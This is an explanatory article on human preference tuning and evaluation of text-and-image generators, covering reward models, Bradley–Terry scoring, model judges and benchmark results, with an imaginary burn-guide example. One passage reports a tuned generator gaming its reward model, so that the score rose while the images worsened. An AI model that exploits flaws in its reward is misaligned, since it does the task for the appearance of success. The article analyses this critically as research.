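# Human Preference Tuning of Text-and-Image Generators and Their Evaluation Against Baselines

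## Generators, preference data and the two uses of human ratings

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Some generators produce only pictures, while newer ones can produce text and pictures together. Developers build both kinds by training a neural network on very large collections of captioned images. Most then use preference tuning, which adjusts the trained network using records of which of two outputs people preferred. To test whether the tuning worked, developers usually show people an output from the tuned model beside one from another system and again ask which is better.

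When raters compare two images, the winner may be prettier, closer to the prompt, or better suited to the person who asked for it, and the vote alone doesn't show which of these applies.

### How the models make pictures and text

Most image generators start from noise, a grid of random values. To train a diffusion model, developers mix varying amounts of noise into real pictures and have the network estimate the noise they added. The training error is the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it until a picture is left. The prompt is an extra input at every step and steers the estimates towards pictures that fit the words. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues, reports that early diffusion models needed hundreds or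 thousands of steps. Flow matching, a closely related method, needs fewer steps. It uses a straight line from a sample of noise to a real picture, where the point at time t is (1 − t) times the noise plus t times the picture. The direction along that line is the picture minus the noise, and the network learns to predict it from any point on the line. To generate a picture, a flow model starts at noise and follows its predicted directions, sometimes in only a handful of steps.

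An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time. In text, tokens are words or fragments of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability based on all the tokens so far, draws one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Large language models generate text this way. Images can be handled the same way once a separate component has turned them into discrete codes. Wu and colleagues describe models that predict these codes one after another, and others that predict a coarse version of the whole image and then finer ones. They report that such models reproduce fine detail somewhat less faithfully but handle words and images with a single architecture.

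A unified model can produce both text and images within one answer. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a recent example that generates text token by token and images by flow matching, in a single sequence. Each image token represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Text tokens can attend only to what precedes them. The parts of an image in progress can attend to one another and to all the finished text and images before them, but the finished text and images can't attend to the unfinished one. So the model can write the first step of a set of instructions, make an image to match it, and then write the second step based on both.

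The output is an interleaved response, a single answer in which text and generated images alternate. *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) collected 100,000 examples of interleaved content from public sources, containing about 538,000 images, and sorted them into travel planning, encyclopaedic explanation, stories and tutorials. In a tutorial, the text gives the steps in order and the images show what things should look like along the way.

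### The burn guide

An imaginary tutorial will serve as a recurring example. A user asks for an illustrated guide for a ten-year-old on treating a small burn. Response A has charming pictures but advises putting ice on the burn. Response B has plain pictures and advises holding the burn under cool running water. B's advice is correct, because cool running water is the standard treatment and ice can damage the skin further.

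We can ask at least four questions about this pair. Which do people prefer? Which is correct? Which is appropriate for a ten-year-old reader and the occasion? And is either one reasonable, meaning that a sensible person in the situation, such as the child's parent, would accept it? The answers can differ. Somebody who has never heard that ice is bad for burns could easily prefer A. B is correct, but if its pictures are so dull that a child gives up on the second page, it isn't suitable for that child.

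### The order of work

Wu and colleagues read ten technical reports on leading generators, published between April 2025 and April 2026, and found that every system was trained in the same sequence of stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The network learns from web images and their captions what things look like and which words go with them. The raw data is plentiful but poor in quality. For HunyuanImage 3.0, a Chinese system, its developers started with more than ten billion images and discarded over half of them. Most teams then continue training on millions of better images at higher resolution.

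The next stage is supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples that experts have chosen for quality, perhaps 100,000 to a million in the last phase. The network still learns by imitation, but from better examples. In *SenseNova-U1.5*, for example, pretraining the image branch took 465,000 training steps and supervised fine-tuning took 10,500.

The usual argument for using preferences is that imitation can improve a generator only so far. Wu and colleagues point out that two images may both follow an instruction while one has more plausible lighting or is more coherent as a scene, and that supervised labels can't capture the difference. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, make a similar point about the training objective. As a network gets better at removing noise, its composition, texture and faithfulness to the prompt improve only to the extent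 that they happen to be correlated with noise removal.

Developers therefore collect preferences next, asking people which of two or more outputs for the same prompt is better. They then tune the generator to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. The method came from language models. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its typical form, in which developers gather people's rankings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those rankings, and then tune the original model to raise the predicted score. The paper's main example is InstructGPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that, after such tuning, followed instructions better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

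The last step is evaluation, in which people or automatic judges choose between the tuned generator's outputs and those of a baseline, often the untuned version of the same generator or a set of competing systems.

### From 137,000 comparisons to millions of votes

*ImageReward* (2023), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, introduced what they called the first general-purpose reward model of human preference for text-to-image generation. They took 10,000 prompts from real users, each with four to nine generated images. Annotators from a professional company, trained with a written guide, rated every image for match with the prompt, quality and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. Inspectors checked the annotations and sent bad ones back. Two months of annotation produced usable rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs of a better and a worse image.

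Larger collections appeared the same year. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning fast generators, reports 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 and about 798,000 choices in HPSv2, both of which researchers still use. Pick-a-Pic also changed who did the judging, using ratings from people who were making pictures in a web application instead of hiring an annotation company.

Public voting sites collect such comparisons on a much larger scale. On LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026), visitors compare pictures from competing models without knowing which model made which. The site had 4,179,342 votes on 38 models by 12 January 2026. By 3 June the site, now called Arena (2026), had 5,367,560 votes on 66 models. On 29 November its art category alone had 953,510 votes on 88 models.

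In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more preference votes lead to a better-tuned generator. They used versions of one reward model trained on different numbers of Arena votes, tuned a generator with each, and had an AI judge compare the results with the untuned generator's. The tuned generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set of over five million. More votes helped, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the win rate more than going from 100,000 to over five million. The team ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

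### Ratings as the target and as the test

Human ratings are used first to set the target for tuning and later to test whether tuning succeeded. Ban and colleagues, researchers at Arena, used them in both ways. They trained their main reward model on about five million Arena votes, and they also took the prompts for tuning from Arena's users. They then put the tuned version of FLUX.2 [dev], an openly available generator, back on the site for visitors to judge blind. Its score rose from 1132.8 to 1202.1. Arena scores are Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses as in chess. By the usual Elo formula, a lead of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

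The pattern goes back to *ImageReward*, which tested its reward model against a human ranking of six generators, based on their outputs for 100 prompts. The model's scores put the generators in exactly the same order. FID, an older automatic measure that compares generated images with real ones in bulk, gave an order almost unrelated to the human one (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is a good result for the reward model, but the researchers ranked the outputs themselves, using the same rules they had given the annotators who supplied the training data. The match therefore shows that the model had learned to apply those rules to new pictures. The test covered only six generators and did not assess the rules themselves.

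Evaluating a tuned generator with new human votes is still far better than evaluating it without them, because they can expose failures that the reward model's score hides. The reward model only approximates what people would say, and tuning can exploit its mistakes. When Ban and colleagues tuned on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. When they added checklists of what each prompt asked for and ruled out, the tuned generator's win rate against the untuned one rose from 50.7% to 64.2%, as judged by an AI.

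They can't expose a mistake that the voters share with the people who supplied the training data. In the burn guide example, suppose that most voters don't know that ice shouldn't be put on a burn, and choose Response A for its pictures. A reward model trained on their votes will score charming pictures highly and give the treatment no weight. Tuning then pushes the generator towards more guides like A. In the final test, voters from the same public compare the tuned generator with the old one, and the tuned one wins. The voters do prefer its guides, and nobody has made a technical error, but the guide still has a ten-year-old putting ice on a burn. A milder version of this problem already occurs with ordinary pictures. Ban and colleagues found that votes carry little information about whether an image includes every object the prompt requested.

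Developers can reduce the circularity by using different people for training and evaluation. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu, Gao and colleagues built their aesthetic reward from annotators' scores of single images, from one to five, on quality and fidelity. They tested the model in a public arena, where voters chose between pairs of images, and its rating rose by 78 points to 1193. Agreement between two groups answering different questions is stronger evidence than asking the first group again. This approach would still be of limited use for the burn guide, since neither procedure includes having someone who knows first aid read the advice.

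### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these problems. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated. If a hundred people compare the two burn guides this week and another hundred compare them next week, a reliable procedure gives nearly the same split both times.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measure of the intended quality. The share of votes for Response A may be a valid measure of how much the guide appeals to people but a worthless measure of whether its advice is correct.

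More votes mainly make the result more reliable. If 80% of voters prefer the guide with the ice, a sample of a hundred might give a figure anywhere from the low seventies to the high eighties, while a sample of a million will give one very close to 80. Evidence about the ice itself has to come from outside the vote, for instance from a first-aid manual.

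## What a preference judgement records

A preference judgement is a person's statement that one of two or more outputs for the same prompt is better. A full record includes the prompt, the outputs, the question the rater was asked, the rater's identity and the answer. Training sets often keep only the prompt, the outputs and the answer, which is enough to count votes but doesn't show what the raters were asked to judge. Raters asked "Which guide do you like more?" and "Which guide gives better first aid?" are judging different things, even if they both choose Response A.

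### Other ways to ask

Researchers also collect judgements in other formats, shown here with the burn guide.

| Format | Applied to the burn guide | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference judgement | Which guide is better, A or B? | A |
| Absolute rating | How good is A, from 1 to 5? (The rater doesn't see B.) | 4 |
| Ranking | Put guides A, B and C in order. | A, C, B |
| Rating on a named attribute | Which guide has clearer pictures? | A |
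| Choice made in use | No question. A parent asks for a guide, gets both and prints one. | The parent prints B |

Rankings and pairwise choices convert into each other fairly easily. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare all six pairs among four generated designs, then turned each designer's six choices into a ranking. A choice someone makes while using a generator is harder to interpret. The parent had a use for the guide, so the choice mattered more to them than it would to a paid rater, but a researcher who sees only the choice has to guess what the parent wanted.

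The usual argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently, so one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) gives this reason for comparing generators side by side instead of scoring images from 1 to 5, and *TIT-Score* (2025) gives a similar one. To test whether a generator could draw five apples when asked for five, however, Google had raters count the apples instead of comparing images.

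How raters are asked to judge images can change which model wins. In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested five models that edit photographs on instruction. Raters first scored each edit by itself, from 1 to 5, on following the instruction, leaving everything else alone, and visual quality. An edit succeeded if its average score was at least 4.5 on all three. Seedream 5.0 Lite succeeded 16.7% of the time and GPT Image 1.5 only 5.7%, largely because GPT Image 1.5 made changes nobody had asked for. Other raters then saw edits side by side and chose the one they preferred. GPT Image 1.5 clearly beat Seedream on the hand-written instructions and tied with it on the rest. These raters compared edits and also had no criteria to follow, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

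### Liking and judging by a standard

A rater can be mistaken in saying "This follows the prompt better" because that judgement applies a standard, whereas "I want this one" only expresses a liking. A rater who enjoys guide A's pictures is hardly wrong to say so, but one who thinks guide A gives better first aid advice is wrong. When two raters disagree about what they like, there may be no error to correct.

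Google's raters answered three questions about the same generators and prompts. For overall preference, they chose the image they "would prefer to see" if they were using the tool. For prompt alignment, they chose the one that "better captures the intent of the prompt" and tried to ignore defects. For visual appeal, they chose the "more appealing" image without seeing the prompt. Midjourney v6 won on appeal, while Google's own Imagen 3 won on alignment and overall preference, so a report that gave only one of these results as "human preference" would be accurate but rather misleading.

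Suppose a rater who knows some first aid compares the two burn guides. She chooses A for its pictures when asked "Which guide would you rather look at?", but B when asked "Which guide gives the right treatment?" Her answers are consistent, but they will look contradictory in a dataset that omits the questions. Naming the standard in the question helps only if the rater knows enough to apply it.

Many studies ask raters what they like and which image better meets a standard in the same question. In *FOCUS* (2025), participants picked the image that showed all the prompt's subjects correctly, or the one they preferred visually if both did equally well, so a recorded vote may reflect either criterion and doesn't show which. *SCALE* (2026) asked which image people preferred overall but told them to consider prompt match, visual quality and photorealism. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) told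 human raters to rank images "as a human evaluator would", which, read literally, means predicting someone else's judgement. *EPIC* (2026) has a cleaner design, with one question about visual quality "without considering prompt alignment" and a separate one about the prompt.

The vagueness is sometimes deliberate. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that people who collect preference data often avoid prescribing criteria, especially to experts, and expect a reward model to learn the criteria from the votes. This makes sense if the experts know what matters and attend to it, but it is riskier when members of the public choose between burn guides.

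### From votes to scores

To turn votes into scores, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a score s and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

If guide A scores 1.2 and guide B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and A's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. A should therefore win about 69 votes in 100. In practice, researchers start with the votes and look for the scores that make those votes most probable. Elo scores use the same formula with a different unit.

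Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean a guide is any good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a reward model trained this way as "an absolute measurement device".

The model also needs several assumptions, and each can fail.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one scale is enough to describe preferences. Raters might split evenly between A and B because one has more charming pictures and the other has sounder advice. If A+ is a copy of A with one spelling mistake corrected, perhaps 95% of raters shown A and A+ would choose A+, since nothing else differs. Because A and B are level, the formula implies that A+ should also beat B 95% of the time. But hardly anyone torn between pictures and advice would be swayed by one spelling mistake. Real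 votes on image generators show related failures. Under Bradley–Terry, if one generator beats a second and the second beats a third, the first should beat the third at least as often as the winner did in either of those matchups. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists PixArt-Alpha, PixArt-Sigma and OpenJourney as a trio whose votes break this rule.

Cycles are a more drastic failure. Suppose a parent ranks three guides A, B, C, a child ranks them B, C, A, and a nurse ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results, although each person is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that consistent individuals can form an inconsistent group. A single person's choices can also form a cycle if different attributes decide different comparisons,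 as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. It is unclear how often cycles occur with images. Zhu and colleagues found none in any single designer's choices, but each designer kept choosing until their ranking settled, which may have removed some. In the generator votes that broke the one-scale rule, one generator still beat every other.

Votes also have to be independent. *SCALE* collected 300 votes from 20 people, so one person's dislike of cartoons could affect 15 votes. Counting these as 15 separate opinions makes the result look more certain than it is. Google limited the problem by having each rater supply only about 2% of the ratings in a study. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) accounted for a similar dependence between votes on the same prompt by keeping them together when it estimated its margin of error.

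The last assumption is that raters are interchangeable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the usual interpretation, in which each output has a fixed value and each vote comes from a randomly drawn annotator. If every child chooses A and every parent chooses B, an equal mix of children and parents gives each guide 50% of the votes, and the guides get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that researchers can't recover the mix of tastes from pairwise votes alone and need rankings of at least three outputs.

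### What a single vote leaves out

A vote for guide A doesn't record the reason for it. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to recover reasons from 18,319 votes on chatbot answers. They had GPT-4o suggest why each winner won, then grouped the suggestions. They found that 21 categories covered more than 89% of the suggestions, with clarity appearing in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. The mix varied by topic: humour mattered for the arts but hardly at all for computer science. When 50 people saw the same pairs and chose from a list of possible reasons, they picked GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time. That is decent support, but these people were also guessing about someone else's vote, and nobody asked the original voters for their reasons.

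The vote also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. If one chatbot fixes the medical advice on one prompt and another improves the spelling on two, the second wins by two votes to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no tuning method using only such comparisons can always find the model people would most want.

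Their remedy is to ask how much a rater would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labellers gave over 25,000 such judgements, and each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary vote. Replacing an error code with a full answer was valued at 6.34, while replacing an accurate definition of "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one was valued at 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes. The amounts evidently weren't just noise, although nobody actually paid anything and the first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of answer it had to predict.

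A vote doesn't show whether either output was acceptable. If both burn guides wrongly recommend ice, one of them still wins. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, Nano Banana Pro had the best absolute ratings but fully succeeded on only 22.3% of edits, so it must often have fallen short even when raters preferred its version.

### Ties and graded scales

Letting raters declare a tie spares them from inventing a preference. But a tie doesn't show whether the outputs are acceptable, because "equal" may mean that both guides are excellent or that both are dangerous. Researchers also have to decide how to treat ties. *TIT-Score* used 15 annotators per pair, and under one of its rules an image won if at least eight annotators expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose that image. An image could therefore win with six votes while seven annotators called it a tie.

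Graded scales, which run from "A much better" to "B much better", record some of a preference's strength. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged the same pairs of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The group is small, but the result suggests many slight preferences are close to random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that training methods built for two-way choices waste these grades, and proposes a statistical model for ordered labels.

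Annotators can still give the same grade for different reasons. Under the instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of judgements on chatbot answers, they choose "much better" both when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and when the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. An annotator could therefore rate guide B much better for its treatment, or guide A much better for its layout.

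A more direct solution is to record the standard along with the vote. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt and then chose a winner, or a tie, under a stated criterion. Output A can then win on "appealing to a child" and output B on "medically sound".

### Seven questions about the same pair

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) examined how such separate judgements relate to the overall choice. They generated images with 14 open models and showed them in pairs to more than 40 AI researchers, who each rated about 30 pairs. For each pair, raters used a five-level scale to say which image was better overall and on each of six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts (stray sparkles or unfinished patches), anatomy (including the shape of objects), composition (the number and position of things),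 objects (whether the requested things appeared) and style. Raters could also mark an attribute as not relevant.

The overall choice correlated strongly with every attribute except objects, and the correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. The researchers suggest that people may not care much whether the requested objects are there, which fits the finding by Ban and colleagues that Arena votes carry little information about missing objects. But the result could also arise if both images usually contained the right objects, because people would then rarely have had a difference in objects to judge. The other correlations may be inflated, since the same person answered all seven questions about a pair and may have rated an image they already liked higher on everything. The unusual pool of raters seems less of a concern, because college students who rated some of the same images gave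 similar answers (correlations of 0.75 to 0.88).

Parthasarathy and colleagues put the same questions to general AI models. GPT-4o's overall choices correlated with people's at 0.46, close to the 0.50 for PickScore, a specialised reward model. But GPT-4o's answers on the separate attributes were almost unrelated to one another, whereas people's answers on attributes such as composition and objects were correlated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall choice depended heavily on whether the objects were present, the attribute that mattered least to people.

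The models did worst on anatomy. In a separate test with computer-rendered bodies, half of which had impossible joints, a human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4o and 52.0% for Claude. Guessing would give 50%. The models tended to reject valid but energetic poses, such as someone kicking a football. These are 2024 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a newer model that matches people's overall choices could still make them for different reasons.

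## Reward models and model judges as stand-ins for human raters

A generator in training produces far more images than people could rate, so developers have another model do most of the rating. Some use a reward model, trained on recorded human votes to score each output. Others use a model judge, a general text-and-vision model given written instructions to compare or grade outputs. Researchers usually measure how well either one replaces people by counting how often it picks the output that people picked.

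### How votes become a scoring network

HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) is a typical recent reward model. It is built on Qwen2-VL, an openly available vision-language model with seven billion parameters. This backbone converts the prompt and image together into a long list of numbers, which a few small layers then reduce to a single score, r.

Training uses pairs of images for the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The standard loss for a pair is

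loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The sigmoid of the difference is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the vote people actually cast, so the loss is small when the scores made that vote likely.

With the earlier scores of 1.2 for burn guide A and 0.4 for B, the network gives a probability of 0.69 that people prefer A. If they did prefer A, the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the network to raise A's score and lower B's. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the network gave to the wrong result, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no further effect.

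Nothing in the loss refers to the reason A won, so the network may be able to lower it simply by detecting charming pictures.

Developers test the finished reward model on image pairs kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred image gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy can't reach 100% if people disagree. If 70% of raters prefer image A, the best a model can do is score A higher, which will match a randomly drawn rater 70% of the time.

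Ma and colleagues changed the standard recipe slightly by having HPSv3 predict a mean and a spread for each score, which makes training less sensitive to annotators' mistakes. This raised accuracy on their own test pairs only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The backbone mattered much more, as accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption matches an image. The reward models PickScore and HPSv2 are adapted versions of CLIP.

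### The votes behind three reward models

| | PickScore | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 584,000 | 1.17 million | 212,000, added to HPSv3's |
| Who chose | Users of a web application | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair; Midjourney users | Annotators, with two rounds of inspection |
| Images | Diffusion models only | 16 generators and real photographs | Qwen-Image only |
| Standard | Overall choice | Overall choice | Prompt-following and aesthetics, separately |

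PickScore was trained on votes from people choosing between images generated from their own prompts, so the voters knew what they had wanted. But the images came from early diffusion models, and a reward model can't learn from them what distinguishes two good images made by a modern generator.

Ma and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of quality by adding newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. A vision-language model captioned the photographs, and the generators used the captions as prompts. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This makes the votes more consistent, but it also screens out people whose taste differs from the artists'. Of the pairs these annotators judged, the team trained only on those with a confidence level above 95%, so the training data included few pairs on which people were divided.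 Their model, HPSv3, correctly predicted 72.8% of the votes in PickScore's test set, compared with 70.5% for PickScore. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 76.9% and PickScore 65.6%.

*HPSv3++* (2026) wrote or collected about 185,000 prompts and used one strong generator, Qwen-Image, to make six images for each. Annotators compared pairs of these images twice, once for faithfulness to the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included anatomy and physical common sense. The reward model gives each image a single score, so when an image wins on faithfulness but loses on aesthetic quality, the two labels pull that score in opposite directions.

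The reported accuracy is 88.1% on prompt-following and 79.1% on aesthetics, but filtering made the test easier. The developers deleted a human label whenever both HPSv3 and a model judge disagreed with it, which removed about a third of the prompt-following labels, from 145,000 to 95,000, and more than a quarter of the aesthetic ones. Many of these labels were probably mistakes, but the filter would also have removed any correct label that both models got wrong.

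HPSv3++ also reached 86.7% on HPSv3's test pairs, ten points above HPSv3. Almost all of that gain came from a second training stage with no new human labels, in which the developers added a component that estimates from an image how capable its generator was. When a pair comes from two different generators, the model could predict many votes by favoring the stronger generator, without examining the images closely. That can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy also rose on pairs from Qwen-Image alone. A human test gives HPSv3++ some independent support. Twelve annotators compared two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, and the version tuned with HPSv3++ won 77.5% of comparisons against the one tuned with HPSv3.

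### Model judges and Multimodal RewardBench 2

A model judge needs no training on votes. A developer can give it both burn guides and a page of instructions, and it can explain its choice. The developer can also change the judge's standard by changing the instructions, whereas a reward model's standard is fixed by its training data. However, judges are usually larger and slower than reward models, and many tend to pick whichever response comes first.

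*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison of the two approaches. It contains 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing responses that interleave text and images, and solving visual problems with written reasoning that may include sketches. The responses came from 23 models and agents, where an agent is a language model that can call tools such as an image generator.

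For the three generative tasks, the team first ran nine model judges on every pair, in both orders. They discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, because these were too easy to help distinguish good judges from bad ones. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then judged each remaining pair without knowing which model made which response. They rated the responses on criteria for the task and gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. The team removed pairs if the three preference ratings were more than four points apart, the average fell near the middle, or the majority vote was a tie. About half of the 5,900 pairs remained.

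The reasoning problems have known answers, so the team ranked the responses in those pairs by correctness instead of preference. The better response in each pair had the right answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The worse one had either a wrong answer or a right answer with reasoning that all three rejected.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately. These are some of the results, as percentages of verdicts that matched the human label:

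| | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| PickScore | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – | – |

The specialised reward models did badly. HPSv3's accuracy fell from 76.9% on its own test pairs to 60.2% here, and ImageReward was barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on images from older generators don't transfer well to newer ones. The removal of easy pairs must also have lowered every model's score. Hu and colleagues knew of no reward model for interleaved responses, so a developer who wanted an automatic rating of the burn guides would have had to use a general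 judge.

Hu and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time (95.6% across the generative tasks), far above the score of even Gemini 3 Pro. They measured this after removing the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, so the figure mainly reflects how well the filter worked. On an ordinary mix of pairs, people would agree less often and the judges would probably score higher, so the real gap is likely to be smaller.

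The model judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do in late 2026. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, a smaller and faster relative of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 70.8% on the text-to-image pairs, about level with GPT-5.

Model judges agreed with people less often when both responses came from the same model. On interleaved responses, GPT-5 agreed with people on 82.1% of pairs from different models and 69.4% of pairs from the same model. This matters for tuning because it often involves ranking several outputs of one generator.

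Hu and colleagues also found a strong bias towards responses with images, using reasoning pairs in which one response was text alone and the other included a picture. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better response had the picture, but only 38.9% of the time, which is below chance, when the better response was text alone. That gap was 49.3 points for GPT-5 and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Taste can't explain it, because the annotators had checked the answers and the reasoning. The team didn't run the same test on tutorials or stories, but anyone who uses a judge to decide whether a guide needs another illustration has reason to be careful.

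### Fixed criteria and criteria for each prompt

One way to improve a judge is to tell it what to look for. Kao and colleagues learned a list of criteria from just 256 pairs with recorded human votes. They had a model explain why each winner might have won and turn the explanations into general statements about good images. A judge then checked every image against every statement, and the probability it gave to the answer "yes" became the image's score on that criterion. The total is a weighted sum,

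score = w₁ · P(yes to criterion 1) + w₂ · P(yes to criterion 2) + …

The team chose the weights that best reproduced the 256 votes, with a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant criteria to zero. They then had the model examine pairs that the weighted criteria still ranked wrongly and propose new criteria, and repeated the process.

With this list, based on a few hundred votes, the small judge Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.5% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, about three points above HPSv3, which was trained on a million votes. HPSv3 did better on its own test votes (74.0% against 63.9%), where the images were more familiar to it. The list barely helped Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 71.4% with it and 70.8% when simply choosing between the two images, perhaps because a strong judge already looks for the things on the list.

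The list helped more when the judge had to score images one at a time, as tuning often requires. Without it, Qwen3-VL-8B scored the preferred image strictly higher in only 26.5% of pairs, mostly because it often gave both images the same score. Counting each tie as half a success raises the figure to 58.0%, close to the 59.4% the model reached when it saw both images together.

This method uses the same checklist for every prompt. The list might usefully include "hands have five fingers", but it would be unlikely to include "advises cool running water". Kao and colleagues contrast this method with RubricRL, an earlier one that writes a new checklist for each prompt during tuning. RubricRL's checklist for the burn guide could include the advice about water, if the model writing it could supply that fact.

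Jin and colleagues' *Omni-Reward* tested whether models can judge pairs of outputs by written criteria as people do. The 3,725 test pairs covered text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. When models could also answer "tie", the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the human judgments 66.5% of the time, and the team's own reward model did so 65.4% of the time. The team's model dropped to 58.7% when they trained it only on general preferences, without the 69,000 examples that included a criterion.

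The benefit of the criterion examples depended on the task. Without them, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 54.9% on text answers and from 59.0% to 53.7% on edited images, but rose slightly on text-to-image pairs, from 58.4% to 59.1%. The highest text-to-image score, 63.9%, belonged to HPSv2, which was not designed to follow written criteria. Perhaps the image that people generally like also tends to win on most of the criteria that annotators wrote. HPSv2 may also have had an advantage because some of the test images came from the collection used to train it. Either way, results on these pairs are weak evidence that a model can set aside general appeal when a criterion requires it.

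### Rich detail and typical subjects

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model's mistakes have a pattern. Two studies looked for particular patterns in reward models.

In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to expand 800 short prompts with details of style, texture and atmosphere. Six generators made images from both versions. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all gave lower average scores to the more detailed images, for every generator. ImageReward's average fell from 0.188 to −0.078 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, but only from 0.982 to 0.967 with the newer FLUX.1-dev. A separate aesthetic scorer that does not use the prompt rated the detailed images higher every time.

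These reward models can score an image lower for containing extra content because developers built them from CLIP and BLIP, older models that learned to match images with captions. Ba and colleagues approximate a CLIP score as the information that the image and prompt share, divided by the square root of the product of the prompt's information and the image's information. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. If the image shows all 4 and nothing else, the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If the image shows those 4 but contains 16 units in all, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5, although the image still shows everything the user asked for. CLIP doesn't literally compute this, but the formula captures why extra content can look like a poorer match.

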